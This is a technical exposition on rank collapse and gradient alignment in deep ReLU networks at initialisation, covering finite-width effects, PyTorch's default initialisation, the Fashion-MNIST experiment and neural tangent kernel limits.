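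Other measures give very different results for the same batch. After 32 layers at infinite width, the activation matrix of 128 unit-length vectors has one singular value of 11.2 and 127 of 0.16. Its stable rank is 1.03, but its effective rank computed from the singular values is 43, and its numerical rank is still 128. The collapse is far from complete by Gowda and Mittal's two-part criterion, described in the first section.

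Centring removes the collapse in this example. The leading singular vector is the batch mean, so subtracting the mean leaves 127 equal singular values, and the centred participation ratio is 127 at every depth. Only the size of the differences between representations changes with depth. For inputs that start at unequal angles, the centred ratio should rise towards its maximum with depth, since all angles approach a common value. At infinite width, someone who measured only the centred ratio would conclude that the network spreads out its inputs better as depth increases.

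The value a neuron passes to its ReLU varies because the random weights differ between networks and the inputs differ within one network. He initialisation keeps the total variance constant. Luther and Seung split this total into the variance across inputs in a fixed network and the squared mean over inputs, averaged over networks. The variance across inputs makes up a share 1 − c of the total, shown in the last column of the table. By layer 32, a typical neuron's mean over the batch is about six times its standard deviation. Such a neuron is either active for almost every input, and so acts as a linear unit, or inactive for almost every input, and contributes nothing.

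They found the same trend in convolutional networks with real images, using 30 random initialisations of each network. In a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ratio of mean to standard deviation rose at every layer. At the last layer it exceeded the prediction for a wide fully connected network, and they attributed the excess to the pooling step, which averages over the whole image. In U-Net, an image segmentation network with 23 convolutional layers, the ratio rose until about layer 12 and then fell, mainly because of skip connections from earlier layers.

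### Finite width

The infinite-width map predicts the same angle in every network of a given depth. In real networks the angle varies, and this variation also changes the average behaviour. Jakub and Nica calculated both the average and the spread for Gaussian weights with He initialisation. They started, as in the linear calculation above, from the squared area of the parallelogram that two activation vectors span. The squared area is a sum over pairs of neurons, so its mean and variance follow from the moments of two correlated Gaussian variables after a ReLU is applied.

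For small angles and large widths, their result is that ln sin²θ changes in each layer by an average of

−(2/(3π)) θ − 2/n

with a variance of about 8/n. The first term is the loss at neurons that are active for only one input, as above. The second term is absent at infinite width. It does not depend on θ, so it continues to shrink the angle by a constant factor per layer after the first term has become negligible. In the end the angle falls exponentially, roughly as exp(−l/n), rather than as 3π/l.

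The value 2/n comes from the number of active neurons. Two nearly aligned inputs activate almost exactly the same neurons, about half of the layer, so the layer acts on both like a linear layer with n/2 neurons. In a linear layer of N neurons, ln sin²θ falls by about 1/N on average, and setting N = n/2 gives 2/n. The layer multiplies the squared sine of a small angle by the ratio of two nearly independent chi-squared variables, each with about n/2 degrees of freedom. The logarithm of each has a variance of about 4/n, so the change in ln sin²θ has a variance of about 8/n.

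At larger angles the two inputs activate different neurons, and the finite-width term is smaller. At 90 degrees, Jakub and Nica's full formula gives about 0.9/n.

### Lyapunov exponents of gated products

The gated matrix products that Haas and colleagues studied provide a separate check. In their model, each layer is a Gaussian matrix followed by random gates, each of which keeps a neuron with probability p and otherwise sets it to zero. The exponents are

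γ_i = ½ ln(2σ²) + ½ E[ψ((t − i + 1)/2)]

where σ² is the weight variance and t is the random number of open gates, which has a binomial distribution. (The formula excludes layers with too few open gates, which are extremely rare at ordinary widths.)

A ReLU network's gates depend on its weights, because a neuron is active exactly when its weighted input is positive. This dependence does not change the distribution of the singular values of the derivative with respect to the input, which is the same as if each gate were independently open with probability one half. Reversing the sign of all of a neuron's incoming weights switches the neuron on or off but does not change the outer product of the weight row with itself. For given gates, the singular values depend on the row only through that product.

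With p = ½ and σ² = 2/n, the gap between the first two exponents is about 1/n. Twice this gap is the average fall in ln sin²θ per layer for nearly aligned inputs, so the two calculations agree to leading order. To the next order, the exponents give a fall of 2/n + 8/n², while Jakub and Nica's expression for the width-dependent term expands to 2/n + 100/n². At width 128, the exponents give 0.0161 and their expression gives 0.0214. Their theorem allows an error of order 1/n², which covers the difference, but the simpler 2/n is the better approximation at this width.

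The first exponent is about −5/(4n), or −0.0099 at width 128, the same value that *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) lists. The activations of a typical input therefore shrink by about 1 per cent per layer, compared with 0.4 per cent in the linear network.

At finite width, the centred activations differ from the infinite-width prediction. Once a batch's activations are nearly aligned, almost the same ReLUs are active for every input, so the differences between activations are multiplied by nearly the same product of random matrices. The ratios between that product's singular values grow with depth, as in a linear network, so the centred activation matrix also approaches rank one when depth is much greater than width.

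### The crossover from one regime to the other

The two terms in the average change are equal when θ = 3π/n. Since θ is about 3π/l at infinite width, this happens at a depth of about n layers. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes this as the general pattern for fully connected networks, where corrections to the infinite-width limit become significant once depth grows in proportion to width.

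Combining the two terms gives a formula for the whole range of depths. In each layer 1/θ rises by 1/(3π) + 1/(nθ), which leads to

1/θ_l ≈ (1/θ_0 + n/(3π)) e^{l/n} − n/(3π)

for inputs that start at a small angle θ_0. For inputs that start at right angles, replacing 1/θ_0 by 10/(3π) reproduces the correction of ten layers above. The table compares the resulting typical angles with those of the linear network from the previous section.

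| Layers | ReLU, infinite width | ReLU, width 128 | Linear, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13° | 11° | 62° |
| 128 | 3.9° | 2.2° | 37° |
| 640 | 0.8° | 0.03° | 5° |

At 32 layers, the finite width changes the typical angle only slightly, and the ReLU accounts for nearly all of the collapse. At 640 layers, the infinite-width formula overestimates the angle by a factor of about 30. By the same formula, the numerical rank of a batch falls to one after a little over 1,000 layers, compared with about 2,700 for the linear network, although individual networks again vary widely.

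Jakub and Nica tested their formulas on 5,000 randomly initialised networks of width 256, with two inputs that started at an angle of 0.1 radians. Their formulas matched the mean and standard deviation of ln sin²θ from layer to layer, whereas the infinite-width map predicted the mean less accurately and predicted no spread. They also predicted the full distribution by treating ln sin²θ as Gaussian at each layer. A statistical test detected no difference between the predicted and simulated distributions at layer 1 or layer 30.

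At these settings, the spread across networks matters more than the shift in the mean. After 30 layers at width 256, the infinite-width map gives an angle of 4.3 degrees and the combined formula gives 3.9. The standard deviation of ln sin²θ is about 0.85, so the angle in an individual network is typically within a factor of 1.5 of the median. Two networks with the same architecture can start with noticeably different degrees of collapse.

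In *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023), Jakub and Nica used the predicted final angle to compare 45 architectures, and those with smaller angles tended to reach lower test accuracy.

### Outputs that barely vary

Luther and Seung passed 100 random Gaussian inputs through simulated networks of depth 50 and widths from 30 to 3,000. Narrower networks kept more of their variance across inputs, and the infinite-width calculation gave an upper bound on the ratio of mean to standard deviation. These results seem at first to contradict the finding that narrow networks collapse faster.

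A narrow network can have smaller angles between its activations but a larger variance across the batch, probably because the variance includes differences in length as well as in direction. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so a batch of parallel activations still varies if their lengths differ. Gaussian inputs with fewer entries differ more in relative length, and a narrow layer also changes the lengths of different inputs by more unequal factors.

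Grzejdziak (2023), in *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, studied the variance of the outputs across a dataset, without dividing by their size. He initialisation keeps this variance constant when averaged over all random networks, but the paper proves that the kurtosis of the outputs grows without limit with depth in networks of bounded width. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, and a high value means that rare, very large outputs make up most of the variance. For Gaussian weights, Grzejdziak's recursion multiplies the kurtosis by about 1 + 5/n per layer, where n is the width, so it grows by about 4 per cent per layer at width 128 and 50 per cent at width 10.

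Most deep, narrow networks therefore produce outputs close to zero. Grzejdziak initialised 10,000 networks of width 10 and depth 100 and passed the whole CIFAR-10 training set through each. After 80 layers, 90 per cent of the networks had an output variance below 0.001. Orthogonal weights gave the same result.

This shrinkage is separate from the loss of angle. Rescaling the activations would restore their size but not the directions that distinguish one input from another. Grzejdziak's theorem also covers linear networks.

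### Networks whose neurons all switch off

A narrow ReLU network can lose its signal entirely. If every neuron in a layer receives a negative number, the layer outputs zero, and without biases so does every later layer. For a single non-zero input, each neuron receives a negative number with probability one half, so all n neurons switch off together with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that the signal is lost somewhere in L layers of width n is

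1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^L

Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, proved this for any symmetric weight distribution, with a separate factor for each layer when the widths differ. When the network maps every input in the batch to zero, the activation matrix has rank 0 rather than 1.

The formula applies to one input, so for a whole batch it is only an upper bound. When inputs point in different directions, a layer rarely outputs zero for all of them at once. In a collapsed network, however, the inputs are nearly aligned, so almost every neuron's pre-activation has the same sign for all of them, and a layer that outputs zero for one input is likely to do so for the rest. This fits the simulations by Lu and colleagues, in which the probability that the whole network was constant came closer to the bound as depth increased.

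For ten layers, the bound is 74 per cent at width 3, 27 per cent at width 5 and 1 per cent at width 10. At width 128 and 32 layers it is about 10⁻³⁷, so this kind of failure affects only very narrow networks. It also explains only a small part of the vanishing outputs that Grzejdziak observed, because the bound is about 7.5 per cent at width 10 and 80 layers.

Gradient descent cannot revive a network that outputs zero for every input, because the gradients of all the weights before the final bias are also zero. Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to reproduce the function |x|, which a two-layer network can represent exactly. About 90 per cent of the runs ended with a constant output, whichever common initialisation and optimiser they used. Under a squared-error loss, the constant was the mean of the target function.

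Random biases prevent the output from becoming exactly zero, because a layer that receives only zeros still passes on its own biases. These biases are the same for every input, so the activation matrix has rank at most one from that layer on.

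## A 32-layer ReLU network that would not learn Fashion-MNIST

PyTorch's default initialisation uses small weights and random biases, which together collapse a ReLU network much faster than He initialisation does. Daneshmand and colleagues started from this default in the experiment that made rank collapse widely known, published in 2020.

### Rank and accuracy against depth

The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing in ten equally common classes. Daneshmand and colleagues built ReLU networks with 1 to 32 hidden layers of 128 neurons each, using PyTorch's default initialisation. Before training, they measured the numerical rank of each network's last hidden layer activations. They then trained each network for 75 epochs (passes through the training set) by stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 128 images. They chose the learning rate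 by grid search and averaged the results over five runs.

The rank of the plain networks collapsed with depth, and those with more than about ten layers learned almost nothing in the time allowed. Networks with batch normalisation kept a high rank at every depth and lost only a little training accuracy by 32 layers.

The limit of about ten layers does not seem to depend much on the length of training. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) trained for 15,000 steps with batches of 32, or eight epochs, in *Theoretical Understanding of Batch-Normalization*, an earlier version of the same work. The published version trained for about 35,000 steps and went through nine times as many images. The limit was about ten layers in both versions.

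The experiment used PyTorch's numerical rank, which counts the singular values above 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ times the largest one. The calculation for He initialisation predicts a rank of one only after about 1,000 layers, but by this measure the networks collapsed much earlier.

### Small weights and shared biases

The default weights have one sixth of the variance of He initialisation. Without biases, this difference would not affect the rank, because the angles between activation vectors in a ReLU network would not depend on the scale of the weights.

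Biases change the angles because they do not shrink along with the signal. PyTorch draws each bias from the same interval as the weights, so a bias acts like a weight on one extra input that always equals 1. A layer therefore treats an activation vector h as if it were the longer vector (h, 1). If two activation vectors have the same squared length q and a dot product p, the angle θ′ between the longer vectors satisfies

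cos θ′ = (p + 1)/(q + 1)

The angle map for a ReLU layer then applies to θ′ instead of the angle between the activations. The new squared length is (q + 1)/6, and the new dot product is that squared length times [sin θ′ + (π − θ′) cos θ′]/π. At the first layer, two inputs of length one at right angles have a θ′ of 60 degrees. In later layers the activations are shorter, so the extra 1 accounts for most of the vector and the angle shrinks even faster.

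The table shows results for 128 orthogonal inputs of length one in very wide networks. The last column is the ratio of the second singular value to the first under the default initialisation with biases.

| Layer | Angle, He weights, no biases | Angle, default weights and biases | σ₂/σ₁, default weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71° | 52° | 0.07 |
| 2 | 60° | 24° | 0.03 |
| 3 | 53° | 10° | 0.01 |
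| 5 | 43° | 1.7° | 0.002 |
| 10 | 29° | 0.02° | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | 13° | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ degrees | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The ratio drops below PyTorch's cut-off at layer 11. At infinite width the 127 smaller singular values are all equal, so the numerical rank drops from 128 to 1 at that layer. At width 128 the singular values spread out, and the rank falls over several layers.

Real pictures differ from one another by more than these inputs do, relative to the size of the biases, so their rank takes a little longer to reach one. A bound on the depth follows from how each layer treats the difference between two inputs. A neuron adds the same bias for both inputs, so the bias cancels from the difference between their weighted sums. Reversing the signs of all the neuron's weights and its bias gives an equally likely neuron. The squared differences that the ReLU passes on in these two cases add up to at most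 the full squared difference, so on average the ReLU passes on at most half. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared difference between two activation vectors by at most

n × 1/(3n) × ½ = 1/6

and the difference itself by about 0.41. This holds at any width, and it becomes nearly an equality once the two inputs activate almost the same neurons.

A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels. If their values run from 0 to 1, each pixel has a variance of at most 1/4, so the squared deviations of 128 pictures from their mean add up to at most 784 × 128/4. The first layer has 784 inputs, so PyTorch gives its weights a variance of 1/(3 × 784), and the total after that layer is at most 128 × 128/(4 × 6) on average. After l layers, the average total is at most 4,096/6^l. Every singular value except the largest is at most the square root of the total, and so on average at most 64/6^(l/2).

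The default initialisation keeps the activations at a mean squared length of 1/5, so 128 nearly identical columns have a σ₁ of about √(128/5), or 5.1. The ratio of 64/6^(l/2) to 5.1 falls below 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ at l = 16, so a batch of pictures should have a numerical rank of one by about layer 16. Rescaling the pixels to unit variance, a common first step in training, would add about one layer.

The same bound implies that the differences become too small for single-precision arithmetic to store after about 22 layers. At 32 layers, the network computes essentially the same output for every picture. A constant output classifies one picture in ten correctly, because the ten classes are equally common.

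The collapse is this fast only when small weights are combined with nonzero biases. With He's weights, PyTorch's biases add 1/6 to the squared length of the activations at each layer, and this addition is common to the whole batch. For inputs of length one, it dilutes the differences between inputs by a factor of only about 2.5 over 32 layers. With small weights, the size of the biases hardly matters as long as they are not zero. Making them ten times smaller would delay the collapse to a numerical rank of one by fewer than three layers.

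The paper does not specify whether the networks in the experiment had biases. Its formulas omit them, but a standard PyTorch layer includes them by default. The reported collapse is evidence that the plain networks had biases, since without them the numerical rank would still be far above one at 32 layers.

### The ordered phase

In signal-propagation theory, a default-initialised ReLU network with biases is in the ordered phase that Poole and colleagues identified, in which any two inputs converge. Schoenholz and colleagues describe this with χ₁, the factor by which a very wide layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs. Inputs converge exponentially if χ₁ is below 1, and nearby inputs separate if it is above 1. For ReLU, χ₁ is n/2 times the weight variance, so it equals 1 under He initialisation and 1/6 under PyTorch's default.

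Inputs converge in this phase because they all share the same biases. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) connect the ordered phase to the extreme case in which biases are much larger than weights, so they outweigh the part of the signal that depends on the input. PyTorch's biases are no larger than its weights, but the input-dependent signal shrinks at every layer.

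The theory by Schoenholz and colleagues does not cover ReLU, because with large enough weights the signal in a ReLU network grows without limit. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, filled this gap. They write the weight variance as σ_w²/n and the bias variance as σ_b². If σ_w² is below 2, the variance of the values entering the ReLU converges to

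σ_b² / (1 − σ_w²/2)

and the correlation between any two inputs converges to 1 exponentially fast. PyTorch's default has σ_w² = 1/3 and σ_b² = 1/(3n), so the formula gives 2/(5n). Half of this, summed over n neurons, is the mean squared length of 1/5 used above.

Hayou and colleagues also showed that such networks barely distinguish their inputs. They initialised ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons in the ordered phase, and the output was nearly constant over a square of input points. With He initialisation and 20 layers of 100 neurons, the output varied much more.

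He initialisation, with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, is the only setting that keeps a ReLU network's signal bounded and avoids exponential convergence. Hayou and colleagues proved that the correlation between two inputs still approaches 1 with these values, at the polynomial rate implied by the angle of 3π/l. According to *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021), ReLU networks with independent weights have no chaotic phase. Choosing the variance well can therefore slow the collapse from exponential to polynomial, but no variance can keep two inputs apart.

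The theory also predicts how deep a network can be and still train, but the predicted limit is too low for this experiment. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ_c layers, where ξ_c is −1/ln χ₁ in the ordered phase. With PyTorch's default initialisation, ξ_c is 0.56 layers, so the predicted limit is just over three layers. The plain networks on Fashion-MNIST trained with up to about ten. One likely reason is that the Fashion-MNIST networks trained for longer, since the runs by Schoenholz and colleagues lasted between 200 and 14,000 steps.

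### The gradients shrink too

The experiment cannot show that loss of rank stopped the deep networks from learning, because their gradients shrank at the same rate. Backpropagation computes a layer's error signal by multiplying the next layer's error by the transposed weight matrix, then setting the entries for inactive neurons to zero. With default weights and half the neurons active, each step multiplies the squared length of the error by one sixth, and so its length by 0.41. Over the 31 steps from the last of 32 hidden layers to the first, the error shrinks to about 10⁻¹² of its original length.

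A grid search over learning rates cannot fix this. A rate large enough to change the first layer's weights at a useful speed would be many orders of magnitude too large for the last layer. The network can still adjust its last layer, but that layer receives nearly the same activations for every image.

Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this kind of exponential change in 240-layer networks of width 300 on MNIST. The squared size of the gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to those predicted by the theory. In their equations, it changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer, which also governs the distance between inputs.

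The match between the two factors is exact for random networks with Gaussian weights and equal layer widths. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, showed that a squared gradient with a random direction at the output has the same probability distribution as the squared distance between two nearby inputs, at any width. This is because a random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors. If the distance between nearby inputs shrinks exponentially in a plain network of this type, the typical size of its gradients must therefore shrink too.

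Finite width hardly affects these numbers. According to Caesar, the logarithm of the squared distance in a ReLU network of width n typically falls by an extra 5/(2n) per layer, which is about 0.02 at width 128. The small default weights already lower that logarithm by 1.79 per layer.

The results with batch normalisation do not distinguish the two explanations either, because batch normalisation both keeps the rank high and removes the shrinkage that small weights cause. It rescales each neuron's values over the batch, so multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the output.

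Daneshmand and colleagues used a different network to argue that vanishing gradients do not explain the failure to learn. They trained VGG19, an image-recognition network with 19 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. It did not learn even with a learning rate 100 times larger. When they replaced the images with random noise, training followed almost the same path. They concluded that gradient descent was taking steps in a random direction rather than small steps in the right one.

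The learning-rate test is weaker than it looks, because at 0.41 per layer, a hundredfold increase makes up for the shrinkage over only about five layers. If the same factor applied throughout VGG19, the error would shrink to about 10⁻⁷ of its size between the last layer of weights and the first, although pooling layers make this figure rough. The test with random noise shows that the updates hardly depended on the pictures, which would also happen if the early layers received almost no gradient and only the last layers changed.

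Two older experiments distinguish between the explanations better, but they support different ones. In one, He and colleagues found that a 30-layer network stalled under the smaller Xavier weights. If the biases started at zero, the smaller weights changed the size of the signals and gradients but not the angles between inputs. Small signals and gradients would then have been enough to stop training, without any extra loss of rank.

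The other experiment used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Schoenholz and colleagues chose it because, near the critical variance, it keeps gradient size stable but destroys the correlation between inputs. Switching off only 1 per cent of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. This limit followed the depth scale for correlations, not the one for gradient size, so losing information about the inputs can limit depth even when gradients keep their size. But dropout pushes two copies of the same input apart rather than making different inputs alike, so the result does not show that a collapse onto one direction would also limit depth.

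Deep plain networks can learn Fashion-MNIST if their initial variances are right. Caesar trained networks of width 64 on it, using an initialisation that keeps the typical distance between nearby inputs constant with depth. The shallow networks were slightly more accurate than those with standard initialisations, and the deep ones were much more accurate, as most of the standard initialisations failed at those depths. The same initialisation also keeps the typical gradient constant, so either property could explain the improvement.

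## Gradients at different inputs in a collapsed network

Each per-sample gradient has two factors, the activation vector and the backward error. Collapse makes the activation vector nearly the same for the whole batch, up to scale. The backward error still varies with the input's label and with the neurons that the input activates, so the gradients may differ.

### The output layer

Suppose the activation matrix of the last hidden layer has exactly rank one. The activation vector of input i is then c_i·u, where u is one vector shared by the whole batch and c_i is a number. The output layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix with one row per output neuron. If e_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs for input i, then the gradient of row k is

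e_{i,k} · c_i · uᵀ

In a collapsed network, the gradients at any two inputs are multiples of the same vector. Daneshmand and colleagues prove this for linear and ReLU networks with any differentiable loss (Proposition 19).

In a collapsed network, each neuron's gradients at different inputs lie on the same line, but their sign and size still depend on the input through the error e_{i,k} and the scale c_i. In a ReLU network c_i is positive, so the sign depends only on the error. In a linear network c_i can also be negative.

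The proposition applies to each output neuron separately, and the gradients of the whole output matrix need not be parallel. For inputs i and j, the cosine between the full gradients is the cosine between e_i and e_j, times the sign of c_i·c_j. With the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss, e_i is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If a ten-class network predicts 0.1 for every class, the error is −0.9 at the correct class and 0.1 at the other nine. The errors of two images of the same class then have a cosine of 1. For two images of different classes, the errors have a dot product of −0.1 and a squared length of 0.9 each, so their cosine is −1/9.

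The batch gradient of any layer is the product of its incoming activations and its backward errors, summed over the batch. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that its rank therefore cannot exceed the rank of either factor. If the incoming activations have rank one, the batch can only change the weight matrix by a rank-one matrix, however many inputs it contains.

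### Ten classes and a loss of 2.303

If the activations are identical as well as parallel, the network makes the same prediction p for every input. The batch gradient of the output matrix is then

(p − ȳ) · hᵀ

where h is the shared activation vector and ȳ lists the share of each class in the batch. The images have dropped out of the formula. If the labels are balanced and the prediction is uniform, p equals ȳ and the gradient is exactly zero.

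When a collapsed network makes the same prediction p for every input, its average loss is −Σ ȳ_k ln p_k, where ȳ_k is the fraction of examples in class k. This loss is smallest when p = ȳ. For ten equally common classes, the minimum is ln 10, or about 2.303, and the accuracy is 10 per cent. If the initial prediction is uneven, training the output layer can lower the loss to this value, but no further.

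The network can still learn how common each class is. If one class made up half of the images and the other nine shared the rest equally, the loss could fall to 1.79 and the accuracy could reach 50 per cent, without any information from the images.

In a random batch of 128 images, the share of each class varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.027. At uniform predictions, the batch error p − ȳ is typically about 9 per cent as long as a single image's error. Each output neuron's weights therefore move back and forth along a fixed line, by an amount that depends on how many images of its class the batch contains. A higher learning rate enlarges these random movements without adding any information.

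A collapsed network can learn slightly more when its activations are parallel but differ in length. In a ReLU network without biases, a brighter image has a longer activation vector, so the collapsed activations still encode overall brightness. If the output layer has no biases either, the class with the largest output is the same for every c_i, and the accuracy stays at 10 per cent on balanced data. With output biases, the network can assign different ranges of brightness to different classes.

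### Aligned gradients in VGG19

In the VGG19 experiment from the previous section, Daneshmand and colleagues also found that the gradients of different images were perfectly aligned without batch normalisation.

The ten-class calculation also explains why the higher learning rate failed and why training followed nearly the same path on random images. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so once the activations coincide, the output layer can learn only that each class is equally likely, which it can also learn from random images. Daneshmand and colleagues described the steps as random, and in the output layer they are random steps along a fixed line.

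The test covers only a network with PyTorch's default initialisation. The paper's introduction claims more broadly that the gradient directions of individual inputs become independent of the input as depth grows. The proposition supports this only for the output layer. In earlier layers, the result depends on the backward errors and differs greatly between He initialisation and PyTorch's default.

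### Backward errors in earlier layers

In a ReLU network with He initialisation, L hidden layers and a single output, let δ_l be the derivative of the output with respect to the values entering the ReLU at layer l.

On the way back through a very wide layer, the transposed weight matrix doubles both the squared length of a backward error and the dot product between two of them. Setting the entries of inactive neurons to zero then halves the squared length, because half the neurons are active for each input. The dot product keeps only the neurons that are active for both inputs. If the incoming activations are at an angle θ, a share (π − θ)/(2π) of the neurons is active for both, because that is the arc of weight directions with a positive output for each input. Each layer therefore multiplies the cosine between the two backward errors by

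2 · (π − θ)/(2π) = 1 − θ/π

This treats the weights on the backward pass as independent of the pattern of active neurons, which the infinite-width limit allows.

The cosine at layer l is the product of these factors from layer l up to layer L. By the angle map for He initialisation, θ is about 3π/k at layer k, so the factor there is about 1 − 3/k. Every factor approaches 1 with depth, but the shortfalls 3/k add up to about 3 ln(L/l), and the product is

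cos(δ_l, δ′_l) ≈ (l/L)³

when l and L are both large. In Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, the proof bounds the same product above and below by powers of approximately l/L, with exponents that both tend to 3.

At the midpoint of a very deep network, the cosine between the gradients at two different inputs is 1/8, and a quarter of the way up it is 1/64. It exceeds one half only in about the last fifth of the layers. Gradients in the late layers align because few layers remain above them in which the two inputs could activate different neurons.

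The cosine between the gradients of a weight matrix at two inputs is the cosine between the backward errors times the cosine between the incoming activations. The table gives both factors for two inputs at right angles in a very wide network with 32 hidden layers, using the exact angle map rather than the cubic approximation. The last column is for PyTorch's default weights and biases.

| Layer | Backward errors, He | Weight gradients, He | Weight gradients, default |
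|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With He initialisation, the two gradients are almost unrelated in the first third of the network, even though the activations have a cosine above 0.85 by layer 10. With PyTorch's default, the inputs converge so quickly that they activate the same neurons from about the fifth layer. The backward errors at the first layer have a cosine of 0.52 however deep the network is, and every layer after the first few has nearly identical gradients for both inputs. The broader claim by Daneshmand and colleagues is therefore almost right for the initialisation they used, but wrong for most layers of a wide network with He initialisation.

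The table describes the derivative of a single output. For the gradient of a loss with ten outputs, each entry must be multiplied by the cosine between the two images' output errors. When predictions are uniform, this cosine is 1 for images of the same class and −1/9 for images of different classes. In layers where the single-output gradients coincide, the loss gradients of a balanced batch therefore cancel, as they do in the output layer.

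This cancellation does not occur in the early layers of a collapsed network. The first layer's inputs are the images themselves, so its batch gradient depends on how the average image differs between classes, even if every layer above it responds the same way to all inputs. Under the default initialisation, gradients shrink as they propagate backward, and the first layer's gradient is about 10¹² times smaller than the last hidden layer's. The useful part of the gradient is therefore also the smallest. He initialisation does not have this problem, because gradients are of similar size in all layers.

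### The cosine over all weights

The neural tangent kernel is the dot product between the gradients of a network's output at two inputs, taken with respect to all the weights. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and showed that a very wide network trained by gradient descent, with weights scaled in a particular way, behaves like a linear model built on this kernel. Dividing the kernel by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them.

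With He initialisation and equal widths, each hidden layer contributes the same squared length to the full gradient. The cosine over all weights is therefore the average of the cosines of the individual layers. In a very deep network the activations are nearly parallel in almost every layer, so only the backward errors matter, and the average is

(1/L) Σ (l/L)³ → ∫₀¹ t³ dt = 1/4

The exact angle map gives 0.28 for the 32-layer network in the table.

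Huang and colleagues proved the limit of 1/4 for any two distinct inputs of length one. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) obtains the same limit from a recurrence. Ignoring smaller terms, the normalised kernel at depth L + 1 is 1 − 4/(L + 1) times its value at depth L, plus 1/(L + 1). The only constant that satisfies this recurrence is 1/4. The paper unrolls it into the sum of the first L + 1 cubes divided by (L + 1)⁴, a discrete version of the integral above.

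The sources disagree slightly about the rate of convergence. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives log(L)/L, which fits the numerical checks by Huang and colleagues, while St-Arnaud and colleagues give 1/L. The logarithm seems correct, because the next term in the expansion of the angle map adds ln(l)/(2π) to 1/θ_l, which shifts the average by an amount proportional to ln(L)/L.

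Nearby inputs take longer to reach the limit. Two inputs that start at a small angle θ₀ have an angle of about 3π/(l + 3π/θ₀) at layer l, so they approach the limit only when the depth is large compared with 3π/θ₀. For inputs 0.1 radians apart, 3π/θ₀ is about 94 layers. At 32 layers, gradients still reflect how similar two inputs are, with a cosine of about 0.68 for inputs 0.1 radians apart and 0.28 for inputs at right angles. St-Arnaud and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the correlation between the inputs, and they argue that depth should stay below this scale for the closest pairs in a training set.

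### Learning with a kernel of 1/4

At the limit, the gradients of any two different inputs have a cosine of 1/4, so a large part of each input's gradient is not shared with the others. Because the cosine is the same for every pair, it does not indicate which inputs resemble each other.

A linear model built on this kernel can memorise its training data but does not generalise to new inputs. Huang and colleagues showed this for two equally sized classes labelled +1 and −1. The kernel matrix of the training set has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, so it is invertible and the model can fit any labels. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. These similarities are all 1/4, and the weights sum to zero because the classes are balanced, so the model predicts 0 for every new input.

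The prediction was tested with kernels computed for networks of up to 2,000 layers. The tasks were to tell 0s from 8s in MNIST and aeroplanes from ships in CIFAR-10, with 200 or 2,000 training images. The models fitted the training data perfectly at every depth, but their test accuracy fell as depth increased. With 200 training images, models at depths of 1,000 layers or more did no better than guessing.

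The kernel degenerates much faster outside the special case of He initialisation. Hayou and colleagues proved that in the ordered phase, which includes PyTorch's default for ReLU, the kernel approaches the same constant for all pairs of inputs exponentially fast. The kernel matrix then becomes close to singular, and the model cannot fit even its training data. On MNIST, linearised training worked at a depth of 30 with an initialisation on the boundary between the phases, where He initialisation lies, and failed with the other initialisations they tried.

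At a depth of 300, the linearised model failed under every initialisation, but stochastic gradient descent still trained the actual network when its initial variances lay on the boundary. Gradient descent changes the activations and gradients, and the kernel at initialisation does not include these changes. A cosine of 1/4 at initialisation therefore does not imply that a deep network cannot learn.

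The limit also assumes a network much wider than it is deep. At finite width n, the angle θ between activations eventually shrinks exponentially, so two inputs stop activating different neurons after a few multiples of n layers. Beyond that depth, the factors 1 − θ/π are so close to 1 that their product hardly falls. Inserting the finite-width angle formula from the section on He initialisation gives an average cosine of about 0.33 when depth equals width and 0.65 when depth is five times the width. Both are probably underestimates, because backward errors in a narrow network, like activations in a linear network, also line up when weight matrices stretch some directions more than others.

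As depth grows at fixed width, the gradients of most layers lose their dependence on the input, except in sign and size. Daneshmand and colleagues had this limit in mind, since their networks had 32 or 128 neurons per layer. Networks with 32 layers of 128 neurons and He weights are still too shallow for this effect to matter much.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the gradients of deep ReLU networks at different inputs become unrelated, so that the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. This looks like the opposite of the problem in the paper on rank collapse, which was published three years later.

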